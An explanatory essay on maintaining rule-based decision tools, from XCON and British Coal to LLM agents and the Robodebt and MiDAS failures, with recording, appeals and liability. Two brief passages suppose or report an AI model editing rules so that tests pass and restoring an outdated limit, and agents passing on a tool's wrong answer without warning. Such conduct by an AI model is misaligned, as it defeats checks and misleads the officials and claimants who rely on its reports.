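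XCON still performed well in 1987, but it was becoming harder to change. Digital had written it in OPS5, a language in which a rule can fire whenever its conditions hold. If several rules can fire at once, the engine uses a general strategy to choose among them. A programmer who wants one step to happen before another has to add conditions that hold the later rule back, rather than simply listing the steps in order.

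One XCON rule, which the University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System* reproduces in English, determines whether a certain disk drive can go into a cabinet. Some of its fourteen conditions describe the equipment, such as the model of computer and the type of drive, but at least six control when the rule fires. One prevents it from firing until XCON has placed all the drives on a different connection, and another until XCON has filled every drive space in a different type of cabinet. If Digital decided to fill those cabinets last, somebody would have to find and edit this rule, even though the drive had not changed.

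According to Neumann, developers had used various tricks over the years to force rules into the right order. They had also used some rules for more than one situation, so a developer who wanted to change a rule couldn't be sure of its original purpose.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, say the maintenance problem was "such a nightmare" that Digital developed a new language, RIME, to deal with it. In RIME, developers assigned rules with a common purpose to a named subtask. They could also give the subtask a standard method, in which rules suggest possible actions, eliminate unsuitable ones, carry out those that remain and review the result. RIME supplied the rules that enforced this sequence, so developers no longer had to invent conditions for it. Templates limited the forms a rule could take. Dividing the rules into modules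 also let each maintainer specialise, which Wright and colleagues say was necessary because the product knowledge had become too complex for one person.

Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME while Digital was still rewriting XCON, so they could judge RIME's potential but not its results. By September 1988 XCON had 10,129 rules. Splitting up rules that had served several situations would itself raise the count, so the total doesn't show that the rewrite failed.

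### What XCON saved

Digital kept paying for this work because XCON was valuable. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* credits it with processing 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, so it eventually passed the 90% that people at Digital had expected in its first year. The same page puts the savings at $25 million a year, as does Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. The University of Auckland's text gives $40 million and attributes the figure to Digital.

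It isn't clear whether these estimates account for the cost of upkeep. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) mention the "ever growing team" that maintained XCON but don't give its size. If the $25 million was the saving before upkeep, Digital would have broken even by spending about $8,000 on each of the 3,100 rules that changed in a year, and it probably spent much less.

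Few organisations could afford anything similar. A tool saves money only if it decides enough cases to cover the cost of keeping its rules up to date. Suppose a benefits tool needs 100 changes a year and each costs £500 in staff time. The office pays £50,000 a year however many claims it receives. With 10,000 claims, upkeep comes to £5 a claim. With 1,000 it comes to £50, and if an official can decide a claim by hand for £30, the office would spend less without the tool.

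### A new maintainer for the Hubble rules

In December 1985 the Space Telescope Science Institute began using an expert system called Transformation. It turned astronomers' descriptions of the observations they wanted into the detailed parameters that the Hubble telescope's planning software needed. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) explain in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* that its main designer maintained the rules for about eight months and then handed them to a colleague who had had little to do with the project.

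Each file held the rules for one goal. For example, all the rules for merging exposures were together, so a newcomer who needed to add one could copy from several others. But the files did not show which rules elsewhere would react to the new one, which was what the newcomer most needed to know.

Lindenmayer and colleagues therefore worked out a way to map the connections between rules. One rule feeds another if its action produces a fact that matches one of the other rule's conditions. In the heating allowance, Rule 2 produces "resident" and Rule 3 produces "low income". Both are conditions of Rule 1, so Rules 2 and 3 each have a link to Rule 1.

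Rules that delete facts are more troublesome. Suppose the council adds a rule that cancels "resident" for anyone who has registered to vote in another district. Fewer people will now qualify under Rule 1, even though nobody has changed it. In a forward-chaining system like Transformation, the result may also depend on which rule fires first. If Rule 1 does, the claimant will already be "eligible" when the program cancels the residence. To find the rules that a deletion affects directly, a maintainer looks up which rules produce the deleted fact, and then which other rules those feed.

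Lindenmayer and colleagues also proposed measuring how interconnected a set of rules is by dividing the number of links by the square of the number of rules. The heating allowance has two links and three rules, so it scores 2/9, or 22%. The score falls as a system grows, even if each change is just as hard to make. If every one of XCON's 6,200 rules fed ten others, the system would score only 0.16%, yet a developer changing a rule would still have ten others to read. The number of links per rule would be more useful for estimating how long a change will take.

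They had not yet built the mapping tool in 1987. Today a short program could produce such a map, and a builder can also rerun a whole library of test cases after each change. The map is still useful because it can reveal a connection that no test case exercises.

### Two statutory sections in one rule

XCON's rules changed when Digital changed its products. Legal rules change when somebody outside the organisation decides that they should, and sometimes nobody announces it. Bench-Capon and Coenen worked on a system for British Coal, whose clerks handled claims from employees for work-related injuries. The company estimated what the clerks had to absorb in a typical year:

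| Source of change | Changes a year |
|---|---|
| Court judgments in British Coal's own cases | 10–20 |
| Relevant judgments about other employers | 5 |
| New statutory instruments (regulations made under an Act) | up to 20 |
| Technical instructions | 10 |
| British Coal's own policy decisions | 10–15 |
| Changes in medical opinion, in other bodies' policies and in views of working methods | 30 |

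The upper figures add up to 100, or about two a week. The changes in the last row are the hardest to keep up with, because no official publishes them as amendments to a rule and somebody at the company has to notice them. They include doctors accepting that a substance can cause dermatitis, or a firm of solicitors starting to issue writs if British Coal doesn't settle within a certain time.

Bench-Capon and Coenen argue that so few organisations used legal expert systems much more because of upkeep than because the systems were hard to build. An owner can't tell whether a system will repay its cost without knowing how long it will last, and a single amendment to the law may suddenly make part of the system useless.

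Their main example is a British pension for very old people. Section 39(1) of the Social Security Act gave it to anyone who was over pensionable age on 5 July 1948 and met certain other conditions. Section 27(1) set pensionable age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An expert who decided these claims in about 1991, 43 years later, might have summed up the law as "men aged 108 and women aged over 103". This would have been the most convenient rule to apply if the claim form asked for the claimant's age.

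It would also have been wrong by the following July, and would have needed correcting every July after that. Writing the rule with dates of birth, as "men born before 5 July 1883 and women born before 5 July 1888", avoids the yearly correction. But both versions still combine two sections of the Act in one rule. If Parliament amended section 27(1) to make the pensionable ages equal, a maintainer could search the program for "60" and find nothing, because the rule would contain only 103 or 1888, which were calculated from it.

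Bench-Capon and Coenen's remedy is to keep the program's structure parallel to the statute's. One rule states the pensionable ages and links to section 27(1). Another gives the pension to people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948 and links to section 39(1). The program does the arithmetic when a claim comes in. When section 27(1) changes, the maintainer can go straight to the rule that came from it, and from there to every rule that mentions pensionable age. A lawyer must still decide whether the amendment should affect people who reached that age before 1948, but the maintainer will now see that the question needs an answer.

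This works only if each rule means the same thing wherever it appears. In OPS5, what a rule does can depend on which other rules compete with it. Bench-Capon and Coenen therefore chose a form of logic in which a person can judge each statement separately.

They also designed tools to support the method. When a source document changed, one tool placed warning triangles on the rules that came from it. Other tools were to look for redundant rules, missing links and contradictions, including contradictions that only appear with certain facts. For example, if one rule says that students are resident and another says that they are not, together they imply that no claimant is a student. This is logically consistent, but the council knows that some claimants are students, so one of the rules must be wrong. The algorithms could not find every such conflict, and some of the tools were still rough specifications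 in 1992. Bench-Capon and Coenen give no figures for how much time the method saved, so the evidence for it consists of examples like the pension.

Bratley and colleagues objected in 1991 that a system cannot decide claims from a copy of the statute alone. They argued that it also needs an expert's knowledge of how to interpret the law and apply its vague terms, and that adding this knowledge would destroy the parallel between the statute and the system's rules. Bench-Capon and Coenen reply that in routine administration this knowledge is also written down, as guidance to the clerks. They say the builder can translate the guidance section by section too, and keep the resulting rules separate from those that come from the Act.

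The reply works for benefits offices, which have such manuals. It is weaker where experienced staff know things that the manual doesn't contain, as they probably did for many of the 30 changes in the last row of British Coal's list. The manual may also contain "men aged 108", in which case the builder should go back to the two sections and use the manual only for questions they don't settle.

### Adding exceptions one case at a time

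An Australian group did nearly the opposite and let experts patch the rules as they worked. Their approach grew out of GARVAN-ES1, a program from the Garvan Institute in Sydney that wrote comments on thyroid hormone test results. Experts accepted about 96% of its comments when it went into use in the mid-1980s and over 99% a few years later, but that improvement took roughly twice as many rules. This agrees with Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate that full expertise takes about twice as many rules as ordinary competence.

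Paul Compton, who worked on the program, noticed that experts seldom explain how they reach conclusions in general. They justify a particular conclusion about a particular case, usually by pointing out how it differs from another case. He and his colleagues designed a method, called ripple-down rules, that requires nothing more of them. It would handle the heating allowance claimant who went into hospital like this:

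1. The tool applies the rule "less than twelve months' unbroken residence, so not resident", and an official sees that the result is wrong.
2. The official enters the right conclusion, "resident".
3. The program displays the earlier case for which somebody wrote the rule, perhaps a person who had just moved from another town.
4. The official picks a fact that separates the two cases, such as that the break was a hospital stay.
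5. The program attaches this to the old rule as an exception.

The program checks the exception only when the old rule has fired, so the official doesn't have to work out how it might affect the rest of the system. If the exception later gives somebody the wrong result, an official can attach a further exception to it.

In the early 1990s a Sydney pathologist used this method to build PEIRS, a program that commented on a much wider range of laboratory tests. It reached about 2,000 rules, at roughly three minutes per rule, or about 100 hours of work. Compton and colleagues reported in 2006 that one laboratory had added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months, while its systems interpreted six million cases. Its pathologists added about 125 rules a week, twice the rate at which XCON's rules changed, alongside their normal work. Some of Compton's co-authors worked for the company that sold the software,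 but the laboratory is unlikely to have kept adding rules if it had found them useless.

These results show that maintenance can be cheap, but the conditions were favourable because a pathologist was already reading the comments and could add an exception when one was wrong. If an agent acts on each verdict without anyone reading the results, no one will add the exceptions the rules need.

The pathologist also had the authority to decide which comment was right. A benefits official can decide that a hospital stay shouldn't count as a break only if the law allows it. Otherwise, the official would be changing the council's policy in three minutes, without telling anyone.

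The method also doesn't help much when a general rule changes. Suppose officials have attached thirty exceptions to a rule that refuses households with incomes of £1,500 a month or more, and the council raises the limit to £1,650. They wrote the exceptions for people refused under the old limit, so somebody has to reread all thirty.

A benefits office could combine the two approaches. It would structure the rules drawn from regulations to match the text, and store officials' exceptions in a separate layer, each linked to the decision that prompted it. When a regulation changed, the office would know which exceptions to review.

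### What became of the early systems

In 1995 Grandon Gill published a telephone survey that traced commercial expert systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

Gill found that many systems had short lives because users never accepted them, or because the company couldn't keep the people who had built them, managed the change from development to maintenance badly, or shifted its priorities. These reasons were more important than technical or economic failure, which did not explain why so many systems were short-lived. Two of them, the loss of the builders and the badly managed change to maintenance, concern who looks after a system once it works. Digital dealt with both through about a year of help from Carnegie-Mellon and a training programme of about the same length. A small office whose only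 rule writer leaves may have nobody who can safely edit the tool.

Agents remove one of the obstacles in Gill's survey, people's reluctance to use the system, because an agent will call whatever tool its developer has connected. But that reluctance was also a crude safeguard, because when staff stopped trusting an outdated program, they stopped opening it and it did no further harm. An agent could keep calling a tool for years after it was abandoned.

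### How much of the work a language model can do

Language models have made it very cheap to draft rules, which is one part of maintenance. The NOMOS compiler turned an airline's whole policy into rules for about a dollar, so drafting one amended rule costs almost nothing. This doesn't mean that maintenance as a whole is now cheap.

But somebody also has to notice that the policy has changed, decide what the change means, and retest the tool. Suppose a typical change takes ten hours: one to notice it, three to agree on its meaning, two to write the new rules, and four to retest. A model that instantly writes perfect rules would save two of those hours. For an office with 100 changes a year, the work would fall from 1,000 hours to 800. These numbers are invented, but a model that only writes the rules can't save more time than people spend writing them.

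Most of the recent evidence is about writing rules rather than maintaining them. In 2025 a team at Georgetown University tested language models on the rules for American food assistance and Medicaid, and concluded that models could speed up turning policy into code but still needed people to check the results. NOMOS and interwhen also started with a policy document that someone had already found, so their results don't show how well a model would keep a set of rules up to date over several years.

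To help notice changes, an office could have a model read every new circular and list the rules that might need updating. This would be much easier if each rule were linked to its source. It is uncertain how many changes the model would miss. NOMOS found no rules in some sections of the airline's policy, although those sections may have contained nothing to enforce. If a model caught 90 of 100 changes a year, ten rules would go out of date every year unless a person caught the missed changes. A model also can't read what nobody has written down, such as the solicitors' new habit at British Coal.

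Interpretation is harder to hand over to a model. Suppose a circular says that the council will "normally disregard short absences for medical treatment". An official has to decide whether four months is short and what "normally" allows. A model can save the official some time by listing the possible readings and finding past claims where they would lead to different decisions, but it has no authority to choose a reading on the council's behalf.

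Retesting takes very little computing, but the right answers have to change along with the rules. If the income limit rises from £1,500 to £1,650 a month, a library of past claims will contain households on £1,580 whom officials correctly refused. The updated tool will approve them, and an automatic test will report a mistake. A language model that edits the rules to pass the tests may then restore the old limit. To prevent this, the office should attach a date to each case and have the tool decide it under the rules for that date. The office also needs new cases, with answers from officials, to test the new rules.

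The tool has to keep its old rules for live claims as well. Someone who applies in May for help with January's heating may be entitled to a decision under January's limit. OpenFisca, an open-source program that began in the French government and calculates taxes and benefits, stores each rate and threshold with the date it takes effect. When a limit rises, the maintainer adds a new dated value and leaves the old one in place.

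This is part of a wider movement called "rules as code", in which governments write an official version of a rule for computers, preferably at the same time as the legal text. If the body that made the regulation published its dated thresholds in this form, every office that used them could update its tools automatically. This would remove much of the work of noticing routine changes and writing the updates, with or without a language model. Somebody would still need to deal with court judgments and vague phrases.

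### How a stale rule looks to an agent

Suppose the council raises the income limit to £1,650 on 1 April and nobody edits Rule 3. On 10 April an agent sends the tool an income of £1,580, and the tool returns "not eligible". That verdict would have been right in March but is now wrong, and it doesn't show which limit the tool applied or when anyone last checked that limit.

The agent's own knowledge may not help, because any limit it remembers from its training data could be even older than the tool's. If the claimant's letter mentions £1,650, the agent has a reason to doubt the verdict, though claimants also make mistakes. A clerk in the same office would probably have heard about the increase from a colleague.

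The tool could return more than a verdict. A more useful reply would contain:

- the limit it applied, and the regulation that the limit came from;
- the dates between which that version of the rule is in force, as far as the council knows;
- the date when somebody last checked the rule against its source;
- the date by which somebody must check it again.

The agent should also have to send the date that the claim concerns, so that the tool can select the right version of the rules or reply that it has none. Ordinary code should compare the review date with today's date. Yang and colleagues found that labels warning of low reliability did little to stop agents from adopting wrong search results, so a review date in the tool's reply may also have little effect. If that date has passed, the surrounding program can send the claim to an official, whatever the agent thinks of the verdict.

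Whoever writes the rule about men aged 108 can tell that day when it should expire. Benefit limits often change at the same time each year, so the council could set Rule 3 to expire every 31 March. Somebody would then have to confirm the limit, even if it hasn't changed, before the tool decides any claims in April.

Only regular reviews will catch a change that an expiry date can't anticipate, such as a judgment that comes out in June, and the council can estimate how often they are worth doing. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a year, spread evenly, and one unannounced change a year makes the tool wrongly refuse 5% of claims until somebody notices. If staff review the rules every three months, the change will go unnoticed for six weeks on average. In that time the council will decide 1,250 claims and wrongly refuse about 62 of them, which costs about £56,000 at its figure of £900 per wrongful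 refusal. Monthly reviews would cut the average delay to two weeks and the cost to about £19,000. The eight extra reviews a year are therefore worthwhile if each costs less than about £4,700.

Correcting Rule 3 may not be enough, because the limit probably appears in other places too. At AT&T, the official product information was in engineering drawings that not everyone could read. Staff reworked it into paper ordering guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which then no longer matched the drawings. Wright and colleagues built their system, PROSE, partly to solve this problem. It had different interfaces for sales staff, engineers and customer service clerks, but all three used the same product rules. The software also checked those rules for consistency, and often flagged a conflict before anyone ran them.

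An agent adds more places where the council could forget to update the limit. It might also be in the agent's instructions, the tool's description, a policy document that the agent can search and the template for refusal letters. If the council updates only Rule 3, the tool will correctly approve a household on £1,580, but an agent whose instructions still contain the old £1,500 limit will treat the approval as a mistake and send the claim to an official. If the council updates only the instructions, the tool will wrongly refuse that household and the agent will be right to send the claim to an official. In both cases, the official will have to work out which copy is out of date. The council can avoid this by storing the limit once, with the dates it applies, and having a program insert it wherever the agent or the tool needs it.

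## Recording decisions, hearing complaints and assigning responsibility

An official who has to find out why a tool refused a household on £1,580 needs to know which limit the tool applied. Early expert systems could supply this kind of information. In MYCIN, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, then type it again to see which rule needed that rule's result, and so on up to the purpose of the consultation. Typing HOW listed the rules that had led to a conclusion.

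### What a rule trace proves

A rule trace is a list of the rules that fired in a case and the facts they used. For the heating allowance claimant who came back from hospital two months ago, it might read: "Rule 2 requires 12 months' unbroken residence. Months entered: 2. Residence not established. Rule 1 fails. Not eligible."

This is good evidence that the tool applied Rule 2 to the number 2, but not that the council meant Rule 2 to exclude people who have been in hospital, or that 2 was the right number to enter. An appeal panel could check every line, find no mistake, and uphold a refusal that nobody at the council would defend.

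A trace also omits the reason for a rule, because the rule itself doesn't include it. One of MYCIN's rules advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. William Clancey, who worked on the program, pointed out in 1983 that displaying this rule did not explain it. The drug can permanently stain growing teeth, and a doctor who knows that can judge whether an infection is serious enough to justify the risk.

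An agent's explanation of its answer is weaker evidence than a rule engine's trace. The engine produces the trace by running the rules, but a language model writes its explanation as more text, which may omit what led to the answer. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents often worked out the right number but then gave the tool's wrong one without a warning.

### The record of a decision

The program that surrounds the agent should therefore write the record, and the agent should have no way to edit it. For each heating allowance claim, the record would contain:

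- each value sent to the tool, the document it came from, and whether the agent read it there, calculated it or assumed it;
- the date the claim concerns, and the versions of the rules, the language model and the agent's instructions;
- the verdict and its rule trace;
- the agent's own answer and reasons, saved before it called the tool;
- any correction or override, with the fact that justified it;
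- the name of whoever made the final decision, or a note that nobody did;
- how the office sent its letter, and whether the letter came back.

With this record, the office can rerun the tool on the same values under the same rules and get the same verdict. It can also find everyone a faulty rule affected. If the tool kept using the old £1,500 limit from 1 April until somebody noticed in June, the council could search for households it had refused in that period on incomes from £1,500 up to £1,650. It could then pay them without waiting for anyone to complain.

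Governments kept using rule-based systems for large numbers of decisions after the expert system boom ended. Timmer and Rietveld (2019), in *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice*, describe Dutch agencies that still do, and warn that careless or secret design can harm people's rights. Two well-documented failures, in Australia and Michigan, date from the 2010s. In both, how officials used the rules' output mattered as much as the rules themselves.

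### Robodebt

In July 2015 the Australian government began an automated search for people who had earned more than they reported while receiving benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, spread each person's annual pay evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

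Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging the earnings over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so this person seems to have hidden $13,000. The method assumes steady pay all year. An expert who advised the later public inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

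Averaging would have done much less harm if officials had used it only to choose cases to investigate. Instead, the department left each person to disprove the results, which covered years as far back as 2010–11. If the person failed to, the department treated the difference as a debt, which it could take from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million of it.

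The arithmetic was correct, so a rule trace would not have exposed the fault, but a record that marked the $1,000 as calculated, with no payslip to support it, might have exposed it.

Many people could have stopped the scheme. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the need for new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March left out averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that Morrison should have asked why the advice had changed.

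The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It also concluded that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and decided that it was lawful. The commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or the three other people it investigated.

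The government ended the scheme in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law and about five years after the government's own lawyers had first raised the problem. In 2021 a judge approved a compensation settlement of about $112 million. The judge was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume "a stuff-up", as The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reported. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These led to a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared, which resulted in a second settlement of up to $548.5 million in June 2026. The last payments are due in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

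The documents that changed the outcome concerned the rule rather than any one person's debt. An office should therefore also record who approved each rule, what legal advice they had, and what they assumed about the people it would apply to.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", fixed sequences of if-then rules. When it found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, the rules produced a finding of deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also stated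 that any false information was unintentional.

The rules treated silence as an admission of guilt. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, when she had little reason to look there, and she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095, plus a penalty of $28,380. The questionnaire had not warned her that failing to reply would lead to this.

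Claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter and treated weeks with no reported income as fraud, according to a 2019 appeal ruling on vLex that summarises their complaint. This repeats Robodebt's averaging mistake and adds an accusation of fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system often lacked information it needed because of a fault in importing data, and that 20,000 or more people were falsely accused.

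Staff could decide cases themselves, but they applied the same logic trees, so they did little to protect anyone from a bad rule. It was also hard to tell afterwards whether a person had been involved. The word "batch" beside a step meant MiDAS had taken it automatically. In one claimant's file, "batch" appeared beside steps taken within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., yet the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions.

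The agency's director had the authority to change the system. Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules, without effect, although the court could not tell which director had received the advice. The consulting firm CSG had recommended that examiners review the system's proposed decisions, but it had also recommended averaging earnings and changing a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months, when staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. The agency was still reviewing old cases in 2017.

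### What complaints reveal about a rule

Because a rule treats everyone with the same facts alike, a successful appeal against it is evidence about all of their cases. Australian tribunals rejected averaging in many cases, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for bringing tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy questions to senior officials. A benefits office could go further. After every successful appeal, it could identify the rule or value that caused the mistake and search its records for other claims with the same fault. Some complaints will be mistaken, as a fifth of the problem reports about R1 were, but checking them takes little effort compared with the harm of leaving a bad rule in place.

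Michigan also had early evidence that the rules were worth examining. An audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) found that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. In cases that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time. This doesn't mean that 79% of the agency's decisions were wrong, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case.

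An appeal helps a person only if the agency waits for the result before acting. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes a man who received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and appealed on time. The agency took his tax refund the following June. It then read what he had sent, decided he had done nothing wrong, and gave the money back. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's benefits agency stop recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise.

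People also need to know what to dispute. A second Michigan audit, covered in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. A heating allowance claimant who reads only "not eligible" has little to reply to, but would know to mention the hospital if the letter read "our records show that you have lived in the district for two months".

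### Who answers for a wrong verdict

*What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two* (Frank, 1988) considered how American courts might divide the blame when an expert system caused harm. No court had yet decided the question. Someone who provides a service is normally liable only for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. A company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it took reasonable care. Frank thought a system built for one client was more like a service, while copies sold to many users were more like a product.

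Under the negligence standard, an expert could be at fault for carelessly supplying a bad rule, a programmer for encoding a good rule badly, and a user for entering the wrong facts or accepting an absurd answer. Frank expected most of the blame to fall on professional users, since a doctor who blamed a diagnostic program would be admitting to having let it practise medicine. The doctor could sue the developer, but would probably lose if the developer had tested the program with reasonable care and warned of its limits. More generally, a human decision between the program's advice and the injury would usually break the chain of causation.

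When an agent takes the user's place, no human makes that decision. The agent can't be sued or lose a licence, so responsibility passes to the organisation that runs it and may extend to the companies that built the agent and the tool. Frank broadly foresaw this, and expected the owners of such systems to become more liable as the systems moved from assisting people to acting independently.

The MiDAS cases give some idea of how courts respond. The software company FAST argued that it had only followed the agency's directions in good faith. In a later *Cahoo* ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected that defence, repeating an appeal court's remark that "MiDAS did not create itself". The claim against FAST could therefore continue, but the court did not find the company liable. In the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), two agency supervisors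 won because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law. The Michigan Supreme Court had already ruled, by four votes to three, that people could seek damages from the state itself. About 40,000 could do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

In Australia, too, the government is paying the compensation. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because too little of the evidence against them was admissible in court. Since it is so hard to hold individuals responsible afterwards, an office should assign responsibility before the agent decides its first claim:

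| What goes wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Rule 2 does not match the council's policy | The official who approved the rule |
| The code does not match the approved rule | The tool's builder |
| The income limit is out of date | The official in charge of its review date |
| The agent enters a weekly wage as a monthly one | The manager of the team that runs the agent |
| An official wrongly refuses a claim that the agent referred | That official, if they had the documents and enough time |

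Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off, and a rule for when they must consider doing so, such as when appeal panels overturn more than one in ten of the refusals they hear.

### Legal duties of oversight

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias". These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for these systems, so an office should check which date now applies.

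The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules defined solely by people, though it includes some that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. The Act could therefore cover the agent but not the heating allowance tool it calls.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain safeguards. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover an automated verdict that officials almost always follow. Britain loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions if the people affected can contest them and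 have a person intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

Michigan's staff would be a hard case for any such test because they were people applying the machine's rules. Even the review that CSG proposed favoured agreeing with the system, since examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed. If a benefits office wants its officials to exercise judgement, it should require as much explanation for agreeing with the tool as for disagreeing.

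Other laws set different limits. Michigan now forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The definition in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* is broader and includes systems that only recommend a decision to a person. After the Royal Commission, the Australian government accepted recommendations for a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them (UTS, 2023).

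### Choosing which decisions to review

The office should also review a random sample of the claims on which the agent and the tool agree. Officials will see many of the disagreements, but they won't see the claims that both got wrong in the same way unless somebody deliberately looks for them.

A measured error rate depends on which cases are sampled. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that a review of some of them found it wrong 93% of the time. If that rate held for all the cases, there would be almost 50,000 false accusations. But the Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93% was for decisions the computer had made. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency was working through about 28,000 fraud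 cases and had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. That is still a terrible error rate, but it is about half the 93% reported in the headlines.

Suppose the benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year. The agent and the tool agree on 7,200 approvals and 2,000 refusals, and officials see the other 800. A wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval, so a program randomly picks 200 of those refusals and 100 of those approvals for review. Officials decide these 300 claims from the documents before seeing the verdict, because people who see a program's answer first tend to follow it. At £30 each, the reviews cost £9,000.

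The officials find that 10 of the 200 refusals (5%) and 1 of the 100 approvals (1%) were wrong. The office should scale up each group separately, which gives about 100 wrong refusals and 72 wrong approvals, together 1.9% of the agreed claims. Scaling up the combined rate of 11 mistakes in 300 would give about 340 mistakes, nearly twice as many, because refusals are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

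Having an official check every refusal becomes worthwhile at an error rate of 3%, and the rate in this sample was 5%. But the sample had only 200 cases, so the true rate could be from about 2.4% to 9%. Before paying £60,000 to check all 2,000 refusals, the office should see what the ten mistakes have in common. If eight of them involved hospital stays, an exception in Rule 2 would prevent most of the harm at much lower cost.

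Reviewers who read only the file will miss facts that it doesn't record, such as why someone didn't reply. A file on someone like Cahoo would contain an unanswered questionnaire whether the person was hiding something or had never seen it. The office should therefore include claims it closed for lack of a reply in its reviews, and telephone some of those people.
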